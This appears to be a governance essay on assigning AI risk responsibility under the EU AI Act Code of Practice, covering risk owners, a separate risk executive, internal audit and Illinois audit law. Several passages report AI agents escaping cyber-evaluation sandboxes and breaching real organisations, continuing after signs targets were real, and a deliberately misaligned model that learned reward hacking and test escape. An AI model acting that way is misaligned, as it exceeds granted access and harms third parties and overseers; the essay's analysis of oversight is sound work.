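A harder version of this case is a model that causes harm during a test. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that July. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act's reporting duty covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

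If the risk executive's staff run such a test, any harm comes from the risk assessment itself. Testing isn't a core business activity in the ordinary sense, so running tests probably doesn't make the risk executive an owner. It would be cleaner for the Head of Research to own the model's risks wherever the company runs it, including in tests, and for the risk executive to answer for the safety of the test setup.

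### A risk that comes from two teams

Suppose a research team makes a model much better at finding weaknesses in software, and a product team lets the model work online for days without supervision. Each team's manager checks only that team's change and finds the risk acceptable, but together the two changes produce a model that can attack companies on its own.

Each manager oversees only part of the activities, so neither owns the combined risk. The executives can't divide that risk in the same way. Under the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "model" in risk assessment and mitigation generally covers all the versions that "in aggregate, constitute the systemic risk(s)". Under one of the recitals, the assessment should also include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software around the model and the computing resources it can use. So if the Head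 of Research owns the model's skills, the Head of Product owns its tools, and nobody owns the two together, the company hasn't assigned the responsibility that the condition describes.

The condition refers to "members" in the plural, so the two executives can own the risk jointly. If they disagree, though, the only person above both of them who could settle it may be the chief executive. It would be simpler to name one executive as the owner of each model and require both teams to tell that person about planned changes. The company could also make whoever adds the last component responsible for having the combination tested, but this fails if two teams launch at the same time without knowing about each other.

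### Research that AI agents carry out

The argument for ownership assumes that people run the research. At Anthropic, AI agents (models that work with some independence) now do a good deal of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task itself, with a person giving a general instruction and supervising. It either led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. When it collaborates, it does large chunks under close human direction.

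Anthropic cautioned that its index is a prototype compiled from Slack messages and other internal records, and that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the index measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company also acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

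Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported that METR, an outside organisation, similarly found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

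A company can therefore still name a human supervisor as the owner. The Code doesn't expressly forbid naming an AI agent instead, but an agent has no bonus or career to lose, so the argument from incentives doesn't apply to it. The Code's glossary also lists AI models among the possible sources of insider threats, so it would be odd to put one in charge of managing the risk.

The harder problem is whether the human supervisor still knows and controls the work. By August 2026, the agents directed by Anthropic's employees were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. In some teams, reading all the agents' output could take more than half the working week, according to a Russian news report on the company's study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The hours measure computation and tool use, so they don't show how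 much useful work the agents did.

Monitoring software fills part of the gap. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a human.

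A research manager in this position can't own the risk by checking each result, but can still control which tasks the agents may take on, what they have access to, and when they have to stop and ask. Every agent, including those started by other agents, should therefore have a named person responsible for it. The research manager also needs to see the cases that the monitors flag, even if the monitoring team works for the risk executive.

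Pressure for speed makes this harder. Agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, so a manager can easily get faster results by requiring fewer approvals. If a company removed the human supervisor altogether, the risk would belong to the executive who allowed the agents to work without one.

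## Support and monitoring by an executive kept apart from research and product

Heads of research and product can misjudge the risks they own, so Measure 8.1 also requires someone to help them and to watch how they manage those risks. The general duty describes this as "supporting and monitoring" the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The condition in the presumption of fulfilment is more demanding:

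- At least one member of the management body in its executive function holds the responsibility, "e.g. a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".
- The responsibility includes "conducting risk assessments".
- The executive "must not also be responsible for" core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development.

A Chief Risk Officer is a senior executive who oversees a company's risks and runs none of its businesses. Most large banks have one. Because the Code calls for "at least one" executive, a company may divide the work between two, and the bar on also being responsible for research or product then applies to both.

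### What the risk executive has to assess

The condition doesn't make clear who must conduct risk assessments. It includes a duty to support and monitor the company's risk processes and measures, "including conducting risk assessments." The phrase may describe the executive's own work, in which case the risk department carries out the assessments. It may instead describe one of the processes the executive supports and monitors, in which case another department could carry them out. A company whose researchers test their own models would keep the presumption only under the second reading.

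The wording suggests that the risk executive should conduct the assessments. "Conducting" has the same form as "supporting" and "monitoring", and the drafters didn't need to explain that risk assessment is a risk management process. The rule's purpose supports this reading, because people who built a model have reasons to hope that it passes. But the general duty doesn't mention conducting assessments, so a company that leaves the testing to its researchers can still argue that it fulfils Measure 8.1, though it can't rely on the presumption.

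The condition only assigns responsibility, so the risk executive's staff don't have to run every test. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during development. Many of these are automated, and the team that trains the model is usually best placed to start them. The risk executive could choose the tests, decide which results count as a warning, and receive the raw data.

Assessment also covers more than testing. As METR notes in its template, the glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include Commitments 2 to 4, and Commitment 4 is the decision whether a risk is acceptable. If the condition uses "risk assessments" in this sense, the risk executive makes that decision. If the executive found the risk unacceptable, the company would hold the model back until it had added mitigations, so the decision would work much like a veto.

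The executives who own the risk could argue that the risk executive only prepares a decision that the owner takes, because the general duty makes the owners responsible for managing the assessment processes. They could also object that the condition leaves out the word "systemic", but this argument is weaker because all of Commitment 8 concerns systemic risk. A company could avoid the dispute by having the risk executive give a written opinion on whether the risk is acceptable and sending any disagreement to the overseers.

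### Advising, assessing and checking

The condition combines advising, assessing and monitoring. Suppose a research team wants to train a model on biology papers. An adviser from the risk department would suggest which papers to leave out, and an assessor would test whether the trained model helps people make pathogens. A monitor would check that the team left out those papers and that the assessor's tests were rigorous enough to be informative.

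Someone who designed the tests is badly placed to review them. They will probably miss any danger they overlooked the first time, and admitting the mistake would be embarrassing. Yet the condition puts assessment and monitoring under the same executive.

Assessors need checking. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of how badly some of its models would behave in cybersecurity tests in 2026. It has since added evaluations for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

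Advising conflicts with monitoring less than making the decision does. An adviser who recommended leaving the papers out of the training data may be slow to notice that the model learned the dangerous material from other sources. But the research team made the final choice, so the adviser has less to defend. A monitor who also gives advice learns more about the work, and researchers are more likely to bring problems to someone who has helped them before.

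OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to do all three jobs. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes it as an internal group of safety leaders from across the company. The group assesses models' capabilities and the adequacy of safeguards, oversees the company's own safety framework, and makes recommendations to its leadership. This could be a good way to meet the general duty. But to qualify for the presumption, OpenAI would also have to name an executive who holds the responsibility, because the condition assigns it to a member of the management body.

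Anthropic also separated doing the work from checking it for the simulated tasks its models practise on during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing these training environments faster than the company could vet them, and some of the environments rewarded cheating. Anthropic stopped all changes to them for about a month from April. The environments' owners tested and fixed them while other teams rebuilt the review process, and every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before its next use. The company reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments that month.

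The human reviewers made mistakes too, sometimes dismissing correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. So separating the two jobs isn't enough if nobody checks what the reviewers approve.

Under the Code, a company could leave assessment with the research department and have the risk executive only monitor it. That would give the executive some distance from the tests, but the people who want to release the model would be testing it, and the company would probably lose the presumption. I think the drafters chose the lesser problem by giving both jobs to the risk executive, because a biased test is hard to repair afterwards, while a company can add a check on an unbiased one. For that check, it could give assessment and monitoring to two separate teams in the risk department, or to two executives who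 are both kept apart from research and product. The internal auditors can also check the whole department, but usually later.

### Who can hold the post

The bar concerns only an executive's other responsibilities. The table applies it to some people whom a company might consider for the post.

| Candidate | Does the bar exclude them? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Research or Head of Product | Yes | |
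| Chief executive | Yes, on the best reading | |
| Chief financial officer | No | Wants the revenue from new models |
| General counsel | No | May think mainly about lawsuits |
| Head of security | Probably not | Would monitor safeguards that their own staff built |
| Former Head of Research | No, because "also" refers to jobs held at the same time | Would assess models that they helped to build |

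Chief executives remain responsible for research even if they hand it over to the Head of Research, because executives who delegate tasks under the Code remain responsible for them. The condition for owning risks also refers to core business activities in almost the same words as the condition for the risk executive, so a chief executive who is responsible enough for research to own its risks can't also be the risk executive.

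The condition still allows the risk executive to report to the chief executive. Most senior executives do, so a rule against it would be hard to follow. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommends that the Chief Risk Officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

The risk executive's reporting line to the board matters because a chief executive who is set on a launch can ignore the risk executive, cut the department's budget or appoint someone more agreeable. The Code has assurance providers report to the overseers, but it doesn't require the same of the risk executive, who may never meet the overseers. A company should add regular meetings between the risk executive and the committee, and let the chief executive dismiss the risk executive only with the committee's consent.

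The bar is harder to apply to a Vice President for safety who runs no research but reports to the Head of Research. Its wording doesn't exclude this person, but the Head of Research, whom it does exclude, would decide their pay and promotion. The company would also struggle to show that someone two levels below the chief executive is a member of the management body in its executive function, even though the Code gives a vice president as an example of one. The presumption should therefore fail. Measure 8.3 supports this, since it lists "sufficient independence" of the staff who assess risks as a sign of a healthy culture.

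The lighter rule for SMEs and SMCs requires at least one person in the executive function to support and monitor the company's risk processes. It doesn't repeat the bar on that person also being responsible for research or product, and it doesn't mention conducting assessments. A startup's technical founder can therefore both train the model and monitor its risks. The bar could be read as still applying because it comes earlier in the same condition, but then the lighter rule would hardly be lighter. All four conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so a founder holding both roles becomes hard to defend if a small company builds one of the most capable models.

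### Whether safety research is a core business activity

Many AI companies have teams that research model safety. Anthropic, for example, says on its voluntary commitments page that its research teams investigate emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research on their own. If such research is a core business activity that may produce systemic risk, the risk executive can't run it.

One argument for counting safety research is that the bar gives "research" as an example and makes no exception for safety. Safety research also shapes the product, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't do anything alarming. Some of it even creates dangerous models on purpose. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 faulty training environments to find out what happens when a company doesn't remove them. The model learned to put high scores first. In simulations, it tended to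 break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

On the other side, the bar covers only "core business activities", and studying a model's dangers isn't what the company sells. The bar can't cover every kind of research, because the risk executive would then lose the people who know how to test models, and the preceding sentence of the same condition makes that executive responsible for the assessments.

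It seems better to assign safety research according to its purpose. Training a commercial model to refuse harmful requests is part of building that model, so it belongs under the Head of Research. If the risk executive ran it, their staff would be assessing their own mitigation. The risk executive can oversee evaluations, and research that looks inside models to explain their behaviour, as long as this work informs decisions about models and doesn't produce the models themselves.

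Some work falls between research and monitoring. The deliberately misaligned model was an experiment, and a safety team under the risk executive could run one like it without breaking the rule that keeps that executive apart from research and product. But while the model exists, someone has to own its risks, and that should be an executive who isn't also monitoring them. A technique that a safety team invents to detect cheating may also become part of ordinary training a few months later. The company should then hand it over to the research department and record the change, even if the inventors would rather keep it.

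### When evaluations reached real organisations

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, though neither company had meant its models to touch anything outside the tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests by its title that the incidents are the first test of the Commission's enforcement of those rules.

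Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. When signs emerged that the targets were real, the newest of the three models involved stopped, but the oldest continued.

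The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism of the monitoring is fair, though Anthropic did find the incidents by going through its own records, and the two victims it could reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

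OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
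- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and fixed some of the weaknesses. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or grasp how much the agents' communication mattered.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which internal team ran its tests. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, but Anthropic doesn't name its responsible staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its tests only as "internal cybersecurity evaluations". It is therefore impossible to tell whether the assessors answered to a head of research or to a separate executive, so the incidents can't show directly whether separation works.

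They do show that both companies watched their tests less closely than much of their other work. Anthropic had put a great deal of effort into security that spring, including moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it wrote afterwards that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't use it on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

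A separate risk executive might have asked why the tests had weaker monitoring than the products. But if that executive's own staff ran the tests, they could easily have missed the problem too, because people think of safety tests as the careful part of the business and a test against fictional targets looks harmless. Anthropic similarly wrote that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

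OpenAI's early warnings point to a different weakness. People noticed something in May and June, but what they knew didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response. Adding a risk executive could make this worse, since information would have to cross another departmental boundary, unless researchers had to report such signs to the risk department at once. An outside review may not solve the problem either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June.

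OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff saw no need to stop. A risk executive can't monitor much without such a rule, because an evaluation can cause damage while executives are still discussing it.

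### Who answers for a dangerous test

If an evaluation can attack a real company, the team that runs it creates risk as well as measuring it. The Code's presumption that responsibility is allocated appropriately should still hold when the risk executive is in charge of that team, because the condition that bars the executive from also running risk-producing activities, such as research and product development, also assigns them the risk assessments.

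The Head of Research owns the risks of an unreleased model, and so can keep it out of a test, for example if the isolation looks weak. Someone outside the assessing team, perhaps from the security department, should check the isolation before the test starts and have the power to stop the test.

Under this arrangement, a Head of Research who worries about an embarrassing result could block a test by calling it unsafe. The company should require a written reason for any refusal and let the risk executive appeal to the chief executive or the oversight committee. A refusal should also delay the model's release, so that the Head of Research gains nothing by blocking the test.

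A company keeps ownership of its models' systemic risks when it works with an outside partner. Measure 8.1 covers risks "stemming from Signatories' models", wherever the models run and even if a supplier makes a mistake. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company's risk owner and risk executive therefore have to treat the partner's test environment as their own, by inspecting it or getting good evidence that someone else has.

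Government testers are harder to inspect. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. No executive at Anthropic could have supervised that test from day to day, but the company controlled who got a version of the model with weaker safeguards. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include verifying that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, telling the model what it may not touch, and monitoring it continuously with software that ends the test and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds.

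## Assurance by internal audit and outside reviewers

Under Measure 8.1, assurance providers report to the overseers on whether the company's risk processes and measures are adequate. For example, Anthropic now asks outside organisations to verify that a test environment is isolated before each evaluation. Assurance providers would check whether the company follows up on these requests and whether its other precautions work.

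Many companies already have a department for this kind of work. Internal audit checks how well a company manages its risks, and it reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. The condition in the presumption of fulfilment builds on that practice:

- The company assigns the responsibility to "a relevant party", for example a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit or "a relevant sub-committee".
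- An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports this party, and so does external assurance "as appropriate".
- The company's internal assurance activities are appropriate.

The Code doesn't define "assurance". In auditing, the word means an informed opinion from someone who didn't do the work, given to someone who has to rely on it. A report that the company's testing is poor is also assurance, and probably the most useful kind.

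The opinion has to cover governance as well as tests and safeguards. In the glossary that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, systemic risk mitigations include "governance mitigations", which are the steps a company takes under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Because this includes Commitment 8, the auditors should also examine how the company allocates responsibility. They could report, for example, that the risk executive has too few staff, or that incident reports regularly miss their deadlines. METR's template Framework limits mitigations to the technical measures in Commitments 5 and 6, but the glossary is clear enough that auditors should use the wider definition.

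### Who may give assurance, and when outsiders must

The Code bars the risk executive from also running research or product, but has no similar rule for the assurance provider. Both the general duty and the condition apply "independent" only to the body that receives the assurance. A company could therefore try to name its Chief Risk Officer as the "relevant party" that provides it.

Giving this role to the Chief Risk Officer should fail the condition, because the officer's staff conduct the risk assessments and the officer would be vouching for their own department. The condition also requires support from an internal audit function, which is independent by definition. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines it as a function that evaluates risk management practices, gives the board objective assurance about them, and is organisationally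 independent of senior management.

The requirement for external assurance is less clear because it applies only "as appropriate". The glossary's definition of "appropriate" includes the word "necessary", so a company can't treat external assurance as purely optional. If none of its internal auditors can judge the quality of a biology test, it needs an outside reviewer who can.

The Code uses softer language for outside assurance, though, than for independent external evaluations of models, which it requires in much firmer terms, so the drafters probably meant to leave companies some discretion. A company that decides against outside assurance should at least record why, since signatories already have to keep track of key decisions in their risk management.

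The condition also refers to "external assurance", not "independent external" assurance, which the glossary defines strictly. Read literally, it would allow the assurance to come from an accounting firm that earns most of its fees from consulting for the company. Such a firm has an obvious reason to be lenient, so the overseers should discount its opinion.

### How assurance differs from monitoring and evaluation

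| Activity | What it examines | Who does it | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Whether research and product teams follow the risk processes from day to day | The risk executive's staff | The risk executive and the risk owners |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do and tends to do | Under the presumption, assessors who answer to the risk executive | Whoever decides about the model |
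| Independent external evaluation | The same, tested by outsiders | Evaluators who don't depend on the company | Whoever decides about the model |
| Assurance | Whether all of this is adequate | Internal auditors, with outsiders where appropriate | The overseers |

Monitoring is the responsibility closest to assurance, because both involve checking other people's work. But the risk executive's staff, who do the monitoring, also help manage the risk. An auditor comes in later and checks, among other things, whether the monitors noticed what they should have.

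The Code treats model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 adds evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. These evaluators need deep access. For monitoring after release, METR's template has the company give them its most capable model versions, the models' reasoning traces, and versions with minimal safety mitigations. Even excellent testing gives the board knowledge only about the model, not about whether the company would have acted on a bad result.

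Suppose a company tests each new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. An evaluator gives the model a set of laboratory problems, compares its answers with those of trained biologists, and judges whether the model has reached the next risk tier.

An auditor starts from the evaluator's report and follows it through the company. For each of the last twelve reports, the auditor might check when the evaluator finished, who received the report and whether the Framework names that person, whether the decision to release came before or after the report, and whether the Model Report sent to the AI Office contains the evaluator's caveats.

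If three of the twelve reports reached the Head of Product after the launch, the process is inadequate, even if all twelve models were harmless. In a fourth case, a summary might have left out the evaluator's warning that there was too little time to test properly. No model evaluation would reveal either problem. An auditor tracing warnings in this way would also have been looking for the kind of gap that kept OpenAI's early warnings from reaching the leaders who handled its July response.

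The auditor also has to assess whether the tests themselves were good, or the opinion would cover only the paperwork. This doesn't always require a biologist, because the Code requires evaluations to be rigorous and its glossary gives signs of rigour that an auditor can look for, such as large enough samples, disclosed settings and reproducible results. An auditor could have an outside laboratory repeat two of the twelve evaluations and compare the results. But if the company's biologists had asked the wrong questions, the repeat would reproduce the mistake, and only a specialist would notice.

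Schuett points out that people outside corporate governance use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that insiders carry out, including tests of a single model. He calls METR an auditor in his article, although METR regards itself as a research organisation. Some scholars would count METR as an internal auditor because it has had contracts with the companies whose models it tested. For Measure 8.1, the label matters less than what the reviewer examined and whether the overseers received the results.

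### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett's article is the most direct defence of putting internal auditors inside companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He wrote it before the Code existed, when nothing obliged these companies to have assurance of any kind. He begins with five problems:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, and nobody may detect them.
2. It is difficult to stop a model from causing harm once a company has released it.
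3. Frontier models can spread quickly.
4. The risks are inherently difficult to assess.
5. The developers don't seem to follow best practices in risk governance.

He argues that an internal audit function could help with some of these problems by identifying ineffective practices, giving the board a more accurate picture of the risks and how well the company handles them, and acting as a contact point for whistleblowers.

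Finding ineffective practices helps most directly with the fifth problem. It also helps indirectly with undetected capabilities and the difficulty of assessment, because an auditor can discover that a company stopped testing too early or relied on one kind of test. Auditors can do much less about the harm and spread of released models. They can check before release that the company protects its model weights, but an audit can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

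The stronger reason for internal audit is probably that it improves the board's picture of the risk. Directors depend on executives for nearly everything they know about a model. Internal auditors report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee, so bad news can reach directors without passing through the executives it might embarrass. But the board gains little if the auditors learn about the models only from the same executives, so the auditors' right to see documents and talk to staff matters as much as their reporting line.

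An auditor is a sensible person for a whistleblower to tell. A researcher who thinks a manager hid a test result can't easily complain to that manager, and an auditor knows how to check the claim. Measure 8.3 lists actively used internal reporting channels as a sign of a healthy risk culture, so auditors could also check whether staff use them and whether anyone acts on the reports. An internal contact can't replace a regulator, and when the Code came out, its Chairs urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, citing the limits of current legal protections.

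Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on how well individuals can identify ineffective practices.

Audits take up the time of the researchers who understand the tests best, often just before a launch. A company can reduce this burden by having auditors use the records it already has to keep. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They needn't keep everything in one place, but doing so saves auditors and researchers a lot of searching.

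I worry more about internal audit being captured than about friction. A Head of Internal Audit whose next promotion depends on the chief executive may learn which subjects to avoid without being told. The oversight committee can limit this risk by appointing the head auditor, setting their pay and meeting them without executives present. Measure 8.1 includes none of these safeguards, and it isn't obvious that the "sufficient independence" of staff in Measure 8.3 extends to auditors.

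The dependence on individual auditors is the hardest problem to fix with rules. Few people can both audit a company and judge a dangerous-capability test, and those who can would probably earn more building models. Schuett reviews research on audits of computer systems, which found that auditors' technical competence and their relationships with the people they audit affect audit quality. An AI company could pair an experienced auditor with a machine-learning engineer on loan from another department, as long as the engineer never reviews their former team.

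Schuett also cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention in other companies. The association may partly reflect that well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. A missed capability may also leave no evidence, unlike fraud, which leaves a trail in the accounts. Schuett found no earlier investigation of internal audit at frontier developers, and he seems appropriately cautious in presenting it as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

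### A company with no audit function that hires an outside firm

Suppose a company is too large for the SME and SMC options but has never had internal auditors. It hires an accounting firm, which reviews its risk processes once a year and presents a report to the board's risk committee.

The company has a good argument that it meets the general duty, even though it seems to have done only the external assurance, which is the only part the duty makes conditional. The Measure accepts that a company may have no internal auditors, so "internal assurance" is best read as the job of keeping the company's own overseers informed, which an outside firm can also do.

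The presumption is more demanding because the outside firm would have to be "equivalent" to an internal audit function, and a firm that visits once a year isn't. Internal auditors are present when a team changes its testing procedure, and they can check a few months later whether anyone fixed the fault they found. An outside firm could match this with a standing contract, year-round access to documents and staff, and a duty to follow up on its own recommendations.

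The condition also refers to the party responsible for assurance as "this individual", which suggests that the company needs to name a person. A senior lawyer or an outside director could commission the firm's work and present the findings. The risk executive and the heads of research and product shouldn't have this role, because they would be choosing who reviews their own work.

If the firm stands in for internal auditors, it can't also provide the external check on their work. Where the risks warrant external assurance as well, the company needs another reviewer. For instance, a research organisation could review the technical tests while the accounting firm reviews how decisions are made. Schuett describes the Combined Assurance Framework, a scheme for coordinating internal and external providers in situations like this one. Without coordination, both reviewers may examine the well-organised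 parts of the process and leave the same parts unreviewed.

### A sub-committee that reports to its own board

A company could instead assign assurance to directors. Suppose three of a board's seven members form a committee that oversees systemic risk. The board also names this committee as its assurance provider, and every December the committee tells the full board that the risk processes are adequate.

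The Code's wording allows much of this. It gives "a relevant sub-committee" as an example, and the full board, in its supervisory function, is a proper recipient. The phrase "this individual" doesn't fit a committee well, but that looks like loose drafting, and the committee's chair could fill the role.

The committee would be judging processes it had overseen all year. If it accepted a weak testing plan in March, it would have to disclose its own mistake to write an honest report in December. The other four directors would hear only one view of the company's risk management, from people with a stake in it.

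The lighter rule for small companies helps show how much support the committee needs. In an SME or SMC, the directors' periodic assessment can consist of approving the company's own assessment of its Framework. A large company would get nearly the same concession if its directors could provide assurance just by reading what executives send them. A sub-committee should therefore qualify for the presumption only if it is supported by an internal audit function, or an equivalent, whose staff do their own testing. Without that support, the sub-committee would be repeating oversight rather than providing assurance.

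With that support, the company could assign assurance to its audit committee and leave oversight with the risk committee, ideally under different chairs. On a small board, the same directors will probably sit on both committees. In that case, the Head of Internal Audit should present the findings to the whole board in person, and the committee can add its comments afterwards.

Under the lighter rule, a startup founder who wrote the Framework will often write the assessment of it too, and the board may approve that assessment after a short discussion. Like having a founder monitor the risks of their own model, this is hard to defend if the model is one of the most capable.

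### Outside audits under Illinois law

In 2026 Illinois made an annual audit by an independent third party a legal duty rather than a matter of judgement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's new AI law on 6 July, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. California and New York had already passed safety and transparency laws for large developers, but neither law requires such an audit.

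The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. They must hire an auditor every year, under these rules:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
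- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
- The developer may protect its secrets, for example by requiring the auditor to read documents on site or by restricting note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. This comes close to requiring the auditor to judge whether a risk executive has real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted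 copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Illinois lawmakers also separated audits from evaluations. A developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its mitigations. The developer must also undergo a separate annual audit, which examines, among other things, whether it follows that framework.

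CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, but his answer doesn't address what standards they should measure a developer against.

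TechNet's objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. This takes judgement, as "substantially complied" suggests, but the auditor has a text to work from. The auditor's task under the Code is harder, because a company can follow a poor Framework perfectly, and an auditor reporting on adequacy must then say that the Framework is poor. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Measure 8.1, where the auditor's best yardsticks are the Code's other commitments and the practices of leading companies.

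For a signatory that falls under both sets of rules, the Illinois audit may not count as external assurance under the Code, because it covers the Illinois duties and the law doesn't require the auditor to report to the board. One firm could do both jobs in a single visit if the company had it also assess whether the risk processes are adequate and report to the oversight committee. The committee should get the full report, since the published copy may omit trade secrets and security details, which are often what the committee most needs to see.

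## A release decision followed through the four responsibilities

Overseers, owners, the risk executive and assurance providers all take part when a company decides whether to release a new model. Suppose a company of 900 people, too large for the Code's SME and SMC options, plans to launch one. Its board consists of the chief executive and eight outside directors, three of whom form the risk committee. The Head of Research and the Head of Product own the systemic risks. The risk executive runs neither department, and her team of six tests the models. The company has no internal audit, so its general counsel has hired an outside firm that can see documents and talk to staff all year. On paper, the company has a good claim to the presumption of fulfilment.

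The company copied its risk tier for cyber-attacks from METR's template Framework. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The Code doesn't prescribe particular tiers, so another company could have set a different threshold. The company's current model solves about a fifth of these challenges. Two weeks before the launch, the new model solves 21 out of 40.

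| Question | What the Code settles | What the company settles |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | The risk executive answers for it, if the company wants the presumption | Who does the testing |
| Has the model reached the tier? | The company must apply a safety margin | The tier and the size of the margin |
| Who must act? | The owners | Which owner does what |
| Who may object? | Room for challenge is a sign of a healthy risk culture | Whether an objection delays the launch |
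| Who approves the release? | Nothing | Everything |
| Who hears about it? | The AI Office, by the time of the launch | When the risk committee hears |
| Who checks afterwards? | An assurance provider, who reports to the overseers | When, and how closely |

### Whether the model has reached the tier

The Head of Product objects, fairly, that 40 challenges are too few. A model with a true success rate between about 37 and 67 per cent could plausibly score 21 out of 40, so the new model may be below the tier. The risk executive replies that her team had only a few days to get the best performance out of the model, so its true ability could just as well be higher.

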